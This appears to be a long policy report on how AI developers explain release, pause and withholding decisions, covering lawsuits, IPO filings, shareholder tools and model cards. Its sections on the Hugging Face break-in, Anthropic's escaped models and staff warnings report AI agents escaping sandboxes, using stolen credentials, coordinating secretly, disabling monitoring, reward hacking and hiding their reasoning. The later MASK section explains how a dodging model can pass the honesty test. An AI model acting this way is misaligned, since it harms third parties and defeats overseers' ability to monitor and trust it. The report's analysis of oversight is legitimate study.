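In response to the subpoena, OpenAI did admit that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which was more than it had disclosed publicly or than outside researchers had found, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). OpenAI counted these incidents itself, and International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* stresses that they were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Representative Casar had asked OpenAI for similar information in August but did not get a number.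 The public learned the number because the state put it in a complaint, and it would probably have stayed in Bonta's files if he had decided not to sue.

The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money it obtained through unfair competition and give up any profits from the misconduct. It also wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The total could be large, depending on how a court counts violations. In a case about pelvic mesh implants, California won about $302 million from Johnson & Johnson because the courts counted more than 240,000 misleading communications separately, at $1,250 each.

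None of these remedies would directly make OpenAI publish its reasons. Discovery, a trial or a settlement like Minnesota's with the tobacco companies is more likely to reveal them.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He told the Associated Press that since the incident the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address models that act against its intentions. He said it had published both detailed technical reports and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework to identify when agents depart from their instructions or goals.

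Pusateri also rejected the charge of stonewalling. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he said OpenAI had engaged "constructively" with Bonta's office and would continue to do so, to share information and advance safety standards across the industry. When the investigation became public, he had said that OpenAI was notifying the affected organisations and continuing a broad review of its models' activity. OpenAI had called the attack a "warning shot" and promised more isolated test environments, tighter controls on agents, and much more spending on ways to intervene quickly when a model misbehaves.

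Some of this is persuasive. Anthropic, Google and Meta have all disclosed break-ins by their models, and California has sued only OpenAI. OpenAI also published far more about the attack than SB 53 required. But rivals' failures don't show that OpenAI's own assurances were true. In the statements the press quoted, Pusateri neither disputed nor explained the figure of 80.

OpenAI could argue that phrases such as "robust monitoring" are too general to be false, or that it believed them and disclosed the problems once it found them. No court has tested any of the state's allegations, including those about the subpoenas. If the two sides keep arguing over documents, a judge may have to decide what OpenAI must hand over, possibly long before a trial.

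### The Federal Trade Commission and the 2025 restructuring

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) protects American consumers from deceptive business practices and can demand records before it sues. In July 2023 the *Washington Post* published a leaked 20-page demand that the commission had sent OpenAI. The commission asked, among many other things, how the company assessed risks before releasing a new model. The public has not seen OpenAI's answers.

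In September 2025 the commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm before and after deployment. It used a power that lets it study an industry without suspecting anyone of an offence. These studies can end in a detailed public report, but they are slow. The commission sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and did not report on them until September 2024. AI developers would release several generations of models in that time.

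State attorneys general had more leverage over OpenAI when it needed something from them. In 2025 the company wanted to restructure its for-profit business, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California could have gone to court to stop it. According to Florida's complaint, half of a $40 billion investment from SoftBank depended on OpenAI removing its cap on investors' profits by early 2026.

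The two officials agreed not to object in October 2025, in return for commitments about safety:

- A safety and security committee of the nonprofit's board can require safeguards, and can halt a release even if the company's rules would otherwise allow it.
- On questions of safety and security, directors of the for-profit company must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.
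- The attorneys general get advance notice of some important changes in how OpenAI governs itself.

These commitments settle who can stop a release and what directors may consider, but they don't require OpenAI to publish the committee's reasons. Critics can use them to ask whether the committee reviewed a particular model before launch and whether it asked for safeguards that OpenAI hadn't planned. The attorneys general can ask OpenAI the same questions, and they have a written agreement to point to.

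### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic took on new duties when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. It had filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on 26 October. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that 93 of the filing's 335 pages cover risks to investors, compared with 38 for SpaceX.

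Some of these risks concern model releases. Anthropic warns that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, and that AI could advance "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* explains that the company might run out of time to assess a model properly. The warning leaves open whether Anthropic would then delay the model or release it anyway, which an investor would want to know.

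In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi complains that the company plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety and treats misalignment mostly as an ordinary problem. He also infers from the filing that Anthropic will take no unilateral steps to slow frontier development beyond letting outside evaluators work inside the company. If he is right, the filing is more cautious about promising safety than the company's public essays, perhaps because investors can sue over the filing.

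People who bought the shares can sue if the registration statement contained an important falsehood or misleading omission, and they don't have to prove that Anthropic meant to deceive them. Opinions get some protection, but the Supreme Court ruled in *Omnicare* (2015) that even a sincere opinion can mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about how it formed that opinion. For example, investors could sue over the omission if a prospectus said, "We believe our testing is adequate," when the company's own testers had just told management it wasn't. The *Omnicare* rule is about as close as American securities law comes to requiring a company to give its reasons.

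A company can also mislead investors by describing something as a possibility after it has happened. In 2021, a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Google's parent for warning of possible privacy problems without mentioning one it had already found. International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* quotes the summary of risks in Anthropic's IPO filing, which says its models "may behave in unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways". By then, its models had broken into other organisations' systems. But the filing cites the recent cybersecurity incidents as an example, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. That disclosure would make such a claim much harder to bring.

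Anthropic must now also publish annual and quarterly reports. Investors can sue over false statements outside those reports, including in a system card, if the company knew the statements were false or was reckless about whether they were true. These suits compensate investors for a fall in the share price, so a misleading account of a release is unlikely to lead to a suit unless it affects the price.

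### Shareholder proposals

Shareholders in a listed American company can put proposals to a vote at its annual meeting. Under the SEC's long-standing rule, someone who has held $25,000 of shares for a year can submit one, and so can someone who has held $2,000 for three years. The results are advisory. Proposals about AI have done quite well at some technology companies:

| Company and year | What the proposal asked for | Approximate support |
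|---|---|---|
| Netflix, 2024 | A report on its use of AI and ethical guidelines | 43% |
| Apple, 2024 | The same | 38% |
| Microsoft, 2024 | A report on the data it uses to train AI | 36% |
| Alphabet, 2024 | A report on misinformation from generative AI | 18% |
| Meta, 2024 | The same | 17% |

None of these proposals passed, and none included a request to explain why a company had released a particular model. Support of 40% can still persuade management to negotiate, because some of the company's largest investors have voted against management's advice.

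The low figures at Alphabet and Meta partly reflect their founders' special shares, which carry extra votes. Anthropic's founders have a similar arrangement. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that a company they own has 50.1% of the votes on general matters, which leaves 49.9% for the shares sold to the public. The founders also hold about 1.7 billion of those ordinary shares. If the remaining 49.9% voted as Apple's shareholders did, a proposal would get about 19% of the vote. *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* (Jarvis, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that shareholders may find it hard to replace directors and managers.

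Shareholders can use a proposal at Anthropic to ask a question in public, but they can't force an answer. They should request one specific document, such as a report on how the board reviewed the latest major release. Someone who bought $25,000 of shares at the listing can't submit a proposal until late 2027. The SEC also made it easier for companies to leave proposals off the ballot in the 2025–26 season, when its staff stopped ruling on most disputes about them.

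Two rights under Delaware law may be more useful, because neither depends on winning a vote. A shareholder with a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing, can ask to inspect board minutes. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors must also balance profit against the company's stated public purpose and the interests of people affected by its conduct. Shareholders who together own $2 million of stock can sue if they think the directors have failed to do this. A pension fund could easily meet that threshold, and its lawyers could then seek records of how the directors weighed a release.

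### When a company's candour becomes evidence

On 10 November, Anthropic amended its filing and warned that the damage from an AI catastrophe might be more than the entire insurance industry could cover. Two days later, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's unfair competition law and quoted the warning as evidence of the danger. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) also quotes chief executives on the risk of catastrophe, including Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly".

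The nonprofits want a court order rather than money. They may struggle to get their case heard, because private plaintiffs under this law must have lost money or property themselves. California's supreme court decided in 2023 that an organisation can sometimes qualify by showing it had to divert staff and resources to deal with the conduct.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta similarly used OpenAI's own disclosures against it. He cited its voluntary disclosure that its agents could disable monitoring, and its later research showing that more capable models are harder to supervise.

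A company that publishes its reasons for a release takes two legal risks. If the reasons are false, an attorney general or an investor can sue for deception. If they are true but include serious doubts, a plaintiff can use them to show that the company knew about a danger and went ahead anyway. Because of these risks, the legally safest document is accurate but says very little.

Lawyers would worry about a post like OpenAI's of May 2025, which called the release of the sycophantic GPT-4o update a mistake. Courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a later repair to prove negligence, because companies might otherwise be afraid to fix things. That rule would help OpenAI keep its withdrawal of the update out of a negligence case, but it probably wouldn't protect the statement that the release was a mistake.

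Evidence from medicine suggests that the fear that candour invites lawsuits may be exaggerated. The University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when the hospital was at fault. Kachalia and colleagues (2010) found that new claims then fell from about 7 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient visits. But the hospitals also paid people promptly, and claims were falling elsewhere in Michigan, so openness may not explain the whole drop. An AI company's explanation also reaches millions of potential plaintiffs at once, rather than one patient.

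Legislators could reduce the conflict by stopping plaintiffs from using a published justification to prove negligence, while leaving companies fully liable for false ones. American law already has a similar rule for air crashes. Lawyers can't use the official investigators' conclusion about the probable cause in a claim for damages, although they can use much of the factual evidence. A rule like this would deprive some injured people of their best evidence.

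### What critics risk

Companies can also use the courts to demand documents from their critics. In 2025, as part of its defence against Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, mostly over its restructuring. They included Encode, the Midas Project and the Future of Life Institute.

A sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena to the home of Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel. Calvin said it demanded his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees about SB 53, which was then before the California legislature. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project said OpenAI wanted to know every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had spoken to about the restructuring. He also said insurers refused to cover the group afterwards.

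Jason Kwon, by then OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas as normal in litigation. He said that several organisations had begun opposing the restructuring after Musk sued, and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding them and whether they were working with Musk. Encode had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case.

OpenAI had reason to ask about funding, because Musk had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015. Encode and the Midas Project, though, said they had received nothing from him. But OpenAI didn't need a list of journalists or messages about a state bill to find out whether Musk was paying for a campaign. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that the subpoenas didn't seem "great" and that saying so might put his career at risk.

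A group that receives such a subpoena can negotiate over its scope or ask a judge to narrow it, but both require a lawyer, which a small nonprofit may not have. The group must also keep the requested documents, since destroying them could be an offence. Publishing a list of funders in advance is one of the easiest precautions, because it answers OpenAI's main stated question.

People who sue can face more personal demands. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI, in the Raine case, had asked the family for a list of everyone who attended Adam's memorial, along with videos and eulogies. The family's lawyers called the request harassment.

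The subpoenas of 2025 didn't silence every group that received them. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, one of the seven recipients, now has a lawyer on the team representing the four nonprofits against OpenAI.

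## Explanations for pausing, withdrawing or withholding a model

A company that holds a model back gives up revenue, so it usually has less to be ashamed of than one that launched too early. It also has less need to explain itself, because SB 53 and the EU code require reports only on models that reach people outside the company, and customers can't complain about a model they have never used. Still, developers have written some of their frankest explanations about models they restricted, paused or shelved. Some did so unprompted, and others because a victim, a reporter or their own staff had spoken first.

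### GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but published a research paper and a much smaller version of the model. In its announcement, it listed the misuses it feared, including fake news articles, impersonation, and automated spam and abuse. The press reported that OpenAI considered the model too dangerous to release, but OpenAI called the decision an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today".

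Nobody had pressed OpenAI to give these reasons. But AI researchers normally shared their models in 2019, so a company named OpenAI could hardly withhold one without explaining why. Afterwards, Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine learning research at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of hyping the model and spreading fear. Other researchers complained that they couldn't study the model's dangers without running it.

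The announcement also lacked a standard for release. OpenAI gave its decision, its reasoning and some sample texts, but readers couldn't tell what finding would persuade it to release the rest.

OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August and the full model in November, publishing a report with the August release and updating it in November. The August report cited a study in which 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. In November OpenAI wrote that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two computer science graduates from Brown University had built their own copy of the full model with about $50,000 worth of computing, so withholding it offered little protection.

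OpenAI had promised in February to discuss its strategy again in six months. The critics therefore can't claim credit for the August report, although they may have influenced what OpenAI chose to study.

### The Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for other AI developers, disclosed in July 2026 that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI then had to explain an event that was already public.

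| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its own models were responsible |
| 23 July | Anthropic begins reviewing its tests |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses that its models broke into three organisations |
| 5 August | Meta discloses a similar break-in |
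| 18 August | OpenAI says it has paused some of its training for two weeks |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report, and METR and Redwood Research publish independent ones |

OpenAI called the break-in an "unprecedented cyber incident" and explained that its models had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, according to KTVU. The company had little choice but to admit responsibility. Outsiders already knew when the attack had happened and who the victim was, and silence would have looked like a cover-up if anyone had later traced the attack to OpenAI. California alleges in its lawsuit that OpenAI learned of the attack from the victim, Hugging Face. If so, the public might have waited much longer for an explanation if Hugging Face had not alerted OpenAI.

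Hugging Face could describe only what had happened on its own systems. It didn't know what OpenAI's staff had noticed beforehand or why they had kept the tests running, and OpenAI's reply to Representative Casar showed that the company was much less forthcoming about those subjects. A victim's disclosure can force a company to admit an incident, but it does much less to reveal the decisions that led to it.

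METR could see more because OpenAI had given it supervised access. It reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

METR also explained the motive differently. OpenAI had said that its models hacked Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*. METR concluded that the agents seemed mostly to be trying to find out how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. This matters for any decision to resume testing, because a company can move an answer key somewhere safer but can't run a test without a scorer.

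Anthropic had more control over its own disclosure. OpenAI's admission probably prompted Anthropic's review, which began two days later. Anthropic declined to identify the three organisations, so outsiders couldn't ask the victims for their side and had to rely on the company's account of what had gone wrong.

Anthropic's S-1 gave more details in October. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, a syndicated report, describes how four models got out of their test environments in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. One kept working on an impossible task until it found a stored password, which it used to become an administrator of someone else's system. It then obtained more credentials, changed settings and read a person's private data.

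Anthropic said in the filing that it had notified everyone affected, but it didn't name the victims. It also said it had found no evidence that the models had tried to evade human oversight, and that it had suspended some cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments. NDTV calls the failures previously undisclosed, though some may be the incidents Anthropic announced in July.

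Outside researchers can find it harder than victims to force an answer. On 28 September Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI, described attempts to hack a Canadian government website. The tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents, but Transluce said it couldn't confidently attribute the attempts to the company, so OpenAI had no definite accusation to answer.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not offer its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the general public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead, Anthropic gave access to a group of technology companies and other organisations so that they could repair widely used software before attackers had similar tools.

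Anthropic published a system card with more than 200 pages of test results for a model it wasn't putting on general sale. It wrote in the card that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required it to withhold the model. This disclosure is useful, but it shows that Anthropic made one of its most important deployment decisions without a published standard. Critics could see what the model could do, but they couldn't tell how much less capable it would have had to be for Anthropic to sell it.

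In late March, *Fortune* forced Anthropic to talk about the model slightly earlier than planned by reporting on a draft announcement that the company had accidentally left publicly accessible. Anthropic then confirmed that it was testing a new model. The existence of a draft suggests that Anthropic would have published its reasons anyway, so the leak is unlikely to have caused the explanation, though it may have affected the date.

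When it had to defend its record, Anthropic said more about how the decision had set it back. In October, Amodei wrote on X that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". *Same Song, New Ticker*, the sceptical Tech Trenches blog post from which this quotation is taken, also points out that an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day of the announcement. Anthropic's reason for restricting the model assumed that it could keep the wrong people out, so a complete justification would also have explained why it trusted its access controls.

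### Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's explanation for restricting Astra, *Path to Astra*, was easier to check in one respect, because readers could look up the definition of the "Critical" threshold in the Preparedness Framework and compare it with the evidence. OpenAI had promised to publish its reasoning for major deployments, so it would probably have written something without new pressure, but the Hugging Face break-in had made a launch without an explanation much harder to defend.

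OpenAI was less forthcoming a few weeks later about a model it did not release. On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. KTVU adds that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns, and that the company said it needed to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour.

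That reason is plausible, but outsiders can't evaluate it without knowing how often the model exceeded its authority, how serious the cases were, and what rate OpenAI would accept. It would also help to know whether the researchers who objected or the test results persuaded management. Reporters had already published much of the explanation by the time OpenAI mentioned the decision in its November post.

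OpenAI had good reasons to write more about Astra than about GPT-6.1 Astra. It wanted customers to trust a product it was about to sell, and a careful account of the product's safeguards could help. A similar account of a withheld model would mostly describe its faults, which might alarm customers who use its predecessor. Critics who want reasons for a withheld model may do better to wait until the company launches the next one. OpenAI will then have a commercial reason to explain how it fixed the behaviour that led it to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra.

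### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic had to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the Commerce Department used export controls against it on 12 June 2026. The company then published a statement in which it described the government's concern and objected to the order.

A statement like this is second-hand evidence of why the government acted. Anthropic could report what officials had told it, but it might not have known all their reasons, and it had an interest in making the order look excessive. The officials made the decision, so the justification had to come from them. Anyone who wants it can request the directive and any assessment behind it, though Protect Democracy's experience suggests that the government will resist.

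Anthropic still had its own decisions to explain, including why it had thought the two models were ready for release. It later released new versions, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Critics can ask what Anthropic changed between June and November and whether those changes addressed the government's concern, and Anthropic can answer both questions without speaking for the government.

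### Staff warnings

On 24 November 2026 Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. The article, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills 2026), cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the companies. Some thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

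The sources gave two technical reasons. The first was that reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for passing tests, and more capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating, which can include bypassing safety restrictions. The second was that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid the reasoning they write out before acting, or wrote a misleading version of it. Researchers have often checked models by reading this reasoning, and a company that relies on it to justify a release has a serious problem if the sources are right. Representative Casar had raised a similar objection to Anthropic's explanation of its break-ins.

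Employees also told Axios they feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. They spoke anonymously and gave no test results that outsiders could check, so the article is better evidence of disagreement inside the companies than of how dangerous any one model is. Casar said Americans deserved to hear from the employees directly. Senator Brian Schatz said it would be indefensible to wait until the following year to act.

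OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. The point about internal models is a good one, because one idea under discussion was to stop selling the strongest models and use them only inside the companies, which would leave the public knowing even less about them.

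The spokesperson also said that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of a recent model to improve security. Most readers learned of the delay six days later, when Amodei published his essay.

### What Anthropic delayed in November

Anthropic's six-week delay to its next model applied to pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, which the company had not yet begun. Many headlines on 30 November gave the impression that it had postponed the model's release by six weeks. Johnson (2026) opened *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* with that claim, and The National also reported that the company was postponing the release. The confusion is understandable, because Amodei described two other delays in the same essay.

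| What Anthropic delayed | For how long | Reason Amodei gave |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next frontier model | At least six weeks, from November to January | To improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment |
| General release of some new frontier models | Until its misuse classifiers improve | The classifiers, which detect attempts to misuse a model, were not good enough for more capable models |
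| Full use of one frontier model inside the company | Not stated | To continue testing and to strengthen monitoring and controls |

Anthropic delayed training and release in separate decisions, for different reasons and apparently for different models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* distinguished between the two. None of the delays involved withdrawing a model already available to customers.

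In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presented these steps as a voluntary start on the legislation he wanted. He wrote that Anthropic had delayed training "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", not because of an incident, and that it would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders.

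Under the five-part test, Amodei's explanation of the training delay gives a clear decision and a reason, but hardly any evidence or standard. He didn't specify which protections Anthropic had to finish before training could begin. He was slightly more precise about the paused releases, writing that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". A company selling AI would prefer not to admit this. The admission would be even more useful if Anthropic published the standard, the classifiers' score and the names of the models it had held back.

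### Did critics cause the delay?

Anthropic was under considerable pressure when the essay appeared. The Center for AI Safety had led its public statement on 18 November. The next day, as Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on AI that builds its own successors. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the company over safety, spoke to them. The Axios article followed five days later.

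All of this came too late to have caused the training delay, if that delay is the one Anthropic described in its share filing of 26 October. Anthropic told investors that it had recently postponed pretraining of a new frontier base model for more than a month. The descriptions match closely, though Anthropic doesn't appear to have confirmed that they refer to the same delay. Earlier critics could still have influenced the decision, since researchers had been leaving the company for months.

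The November critics have a better claim to have influenced how Anthropic explained it. Securities law gave the company a strong reason to disclose the delay to investors, but not to publish an essay of more than 4,000 words with a list of staff transfers. Its stated reason also became broader:

- On 26 October, it told investors it wanted to protect the model's weights and its intellectual property from theft.
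- On 24 November, it told Axios it had delayed training to allow for more security.
- On 30 November, Amodei added that Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment.

The protesters and the worried employees cared most about alignment. But Anthropic had been moving staff to alignment work before November, and a company may tell investors about the risk that is easiest to express in money. The essay was also long and detailed enough that Amodei had probably begun it before Axios published.

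The timing of the paused releases is less clear. Anthropic did not mention them in the reply that Axios quoted, and Amodei called them recent without giving a date. The article may have encouraged him to disclose them, but the evidence is too weak to conclude that it caused the pause.

### How outsiders could check the delay

Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the delay had happened, since outsiders had not seen the original November date and will not see when training starts. The writer still believes there was some delay, because a false statement in the share filing would carry legal risk, but notes that Anthropic decides for itself when its security is good enough to proceed.

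Embedded evaluators could solve part of this problem. According to Johnson, Anthropic has given METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access". METR had already worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October, studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It reported in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. An organisation that can measure this could presumably also confirm when a training run was due to start and why it didn't.

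That access has limits. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi also doubts that either Anthropic or OpenAI has given evaluators everything an employee would see. But a confirmation of two dates would be much easier to publish than research data, because it would reveal almost nothing about how Anthropic builds its models.

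Amodei also announced that after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. This restraint, too, needs an outside check, because Anthropic can use the model for safety research during the wait and someone has to decide which research counts as safety. Amodei wants Congress to require all frontier developers to wait 60 to 90 days.

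### Danger as advertising

A company that says its model is too dangerous to release is also telling customers and investors that the model is very powerful. Critics made this complaint about OpenAI over GPT-2 and have since made it about Anthropic. Tech Trenches makes the most detailed case by listing dates. In 2026 Amodei called for a slowdown 10 days before Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and he published his second essay 11 days after the company's shares began trading. The writer concedes that nobody can prove the timing was deliberate.

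The dates are weak evidence by themselves. Anthropic released major models in February, April, June, September and November 2026 and was preparing to sell shares, so almost anything Amodei published would have appeared within a few weeks of a launch or a financial event.

The share price doesn't answer the question either. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the second essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, but the index provider MSCI was adding the company to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy the shares. On the day of the Axios article, the shares had fallen below their offer price before the market opened. Two days of trading are too few to show whether investors like hearing about danger from a chief executive who claims to have it under control and dislike hearing about it from his staff.

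Anthropic has described the same subjects differently to different audiences. thezvi concluded from the share filing that Anthropic's core business plan was to have AI improve AI, and that it expected to lose to rivals if the plan failed. But in the essay, Amodei asked Congress to limit how fast companies could do this. In October, Politico had reported on a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress. According to Tech Trenches, the bill would have let only the Commerce Department ask a court to halt a model, and overridden state rules on risk disclosure. Anthropic said two days later that it would change the part about state laws. By November, Amodei was arguing that states should be free to go further in most areas.

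Amodei (2026) acknowledged the suspicion in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that Anthropic tells the public about AI's risks "even when this gets us accused of hype, 'doomerism', or regulatory capture". The commentator saanyaojha, in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, rejected the charge that Amodei stokes fear to protect his company's market position, and saw him as someone who feels obliged to describe what he expects. But that is a judgement of his character, and readers who distrust him have no reason to share it.

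A better reply is that Anthropic's warnings have sometimes come with delays that set it back against competitors, and that outsiders have confirmed part of what it warned about. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Holding Mythos back for four months presumably set Anthropic back further. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview and found it was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which it did in three of ten attempts. This shows that Anthropic hadn't invented the ability it was warning about, though it doesn't show that Mythos could have broken into a well-protected company, because the simulation had no active defenders.

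A warning can be true and also good for business, so critics don't need to know why a company published one. They can ask for the details an advertisement would leave out. For the training delay, the most useful questions are which protections Anthropic must have in place before pretraining begins and who outside the company will confirm that they are in place. January is a natural deadline for answers, because Anthropic must then decide whether to start training or wait longer.

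## How to judge the document a company publishes

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview is more than 200 pages long, while xAI's first model card is seven, not counting references. A document of either length can omit why the company released the model, and few critics have time to read every page. Reading in a fixed order makes it easier to find the reasons, or to establish that the document gives none.

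### Six steps

1. Find the decision, and check which version of the model it covers.
2. Find the standard, and when the company set it. It is often in a separate safety framework. A company that sets a limit after testing a model may have chosen one the model would pass.
3. Match each claim to a test. For every statement such as "low risk", write down the result that supports it, and check that the company tested the version people use.
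4. Check what result would have blocked the release. If no score could have stopped it, the test played little part in the decision.
5. Note what is missing, by comparing the document with the tests the framework promises and with the company's previous card.
6. See who outside the company verified anything, who chose them, what they saw, and whether the company could stop them publishing.

In a long card, searching for "threshold", "rule out" and "we believe" is a quick way to find the sentences that matter.

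### xAI's first card

xAI put the same date, 20 August 2025, on its first card and on its finished safety framework, six weeks after it released Grok 4. In xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), the company concluded that the model "overall presents a low risk for malicious use and loss of control". It didn't explain why it had released the model in July, or who approved the release.

xAI's framework (2025) sets two limits for deploying a model. The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it must lie in fewer than 1 in 2 cases on MASK, a test of honesty. The model card omits both limits, so someone who read only the card would see a dishonesty rate of 0.43 and have nothing to compare it with.

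The dates are a bigger problem. The earlier version of the framework was a draft from February. xAI (2025) expected the draft to apply to models not yet in development and promised to update it within three months. Readers can't tell from the finished framework which standard xAI applied when it launched Grok 4 in July. The late model card also describes the safeguards Grok 4 had in August, which may have been better than those it had at launch.

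Critics can find more gaps by matching claims to tests. Grok 4's score of 0.43 is below the limit for dishonesty, but xAI reported it only for the version it sells to developers, not for the consumer app. The company had also instructed the model to be honest. It wrote that this instruction sharply reduced deception, but it didn't publish the model's score without the instruction.

xAI reported the wrong test for misuse. The framework's limit applies to biology and chemistry questions that xAI developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, but the card gave results for a broad set of criminal requests, almost all of which Grok 4 refused. The difference matters because Grok 4 scored between 60% and 71% on a test of practical virology, on which human experts scored about 22%, so xAI was relying on refusals and filters to keep that knowledge from people who would misuse it. The blogger ailabwatch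 reported in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that after the card came out, Grok 4 still answered a direct request for instructions on making a nerve agent, and stopped about a week later.

The only outside evidence in the card is a reference to "third-party testing" of Grok 4's hacking ability. According to ailabwatch, the first version named the UK AI Security Institute as the tester, but xAI removed the name within two days without changing the date on the card. xAI may have had an innocent reason, such as an objection from the institute to the wording.

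### What MASK measures

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tried to measure whether a model says what it believes, rather than whether its beliefs are correct. They wrote 1,500 examples, published 1,000 and withheld the rest to detect models tuned to the public ones. Dan Hendrycks, a co-author, advises xAI.

Each example begins with a prompt that gives the model an incentive to lie about a known fact. In one, the model plays a marketing assistant at San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The researchers then ask the model about the same fact at least three times without any pressure, to establish what it believes. Another AI model converts each answer into a definite position. The researchers count the answer under pressure as a lie if it contradicts the model's consistent belief.

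Ren and colleagues don't count it as a lie if the model dodges the question, refuses to answer or has no consistent belief. A model could therefore lie in 49% of cases, dodge the other 51%, and pass xAI's test without ever telling the truth under pressure. The 50% limit wasn't demanding by the standards of the time either. Ren and colleagues listed scores for ten well-known models, and eight were already below the limit. One of the two above it was xAI's Grok 2, at 63%.

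ailabwatch raised a more basic objection, that MASK mostly tests whether a model puts its instructions ahead of honesty. Researchers who worry about catastrophe are more concerned about a model that secretly pursues its own goals. Such a model would have good reason to answer honestly in a test, so that its developer would trust and deploy it. xAI acknowledged in the framework that a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

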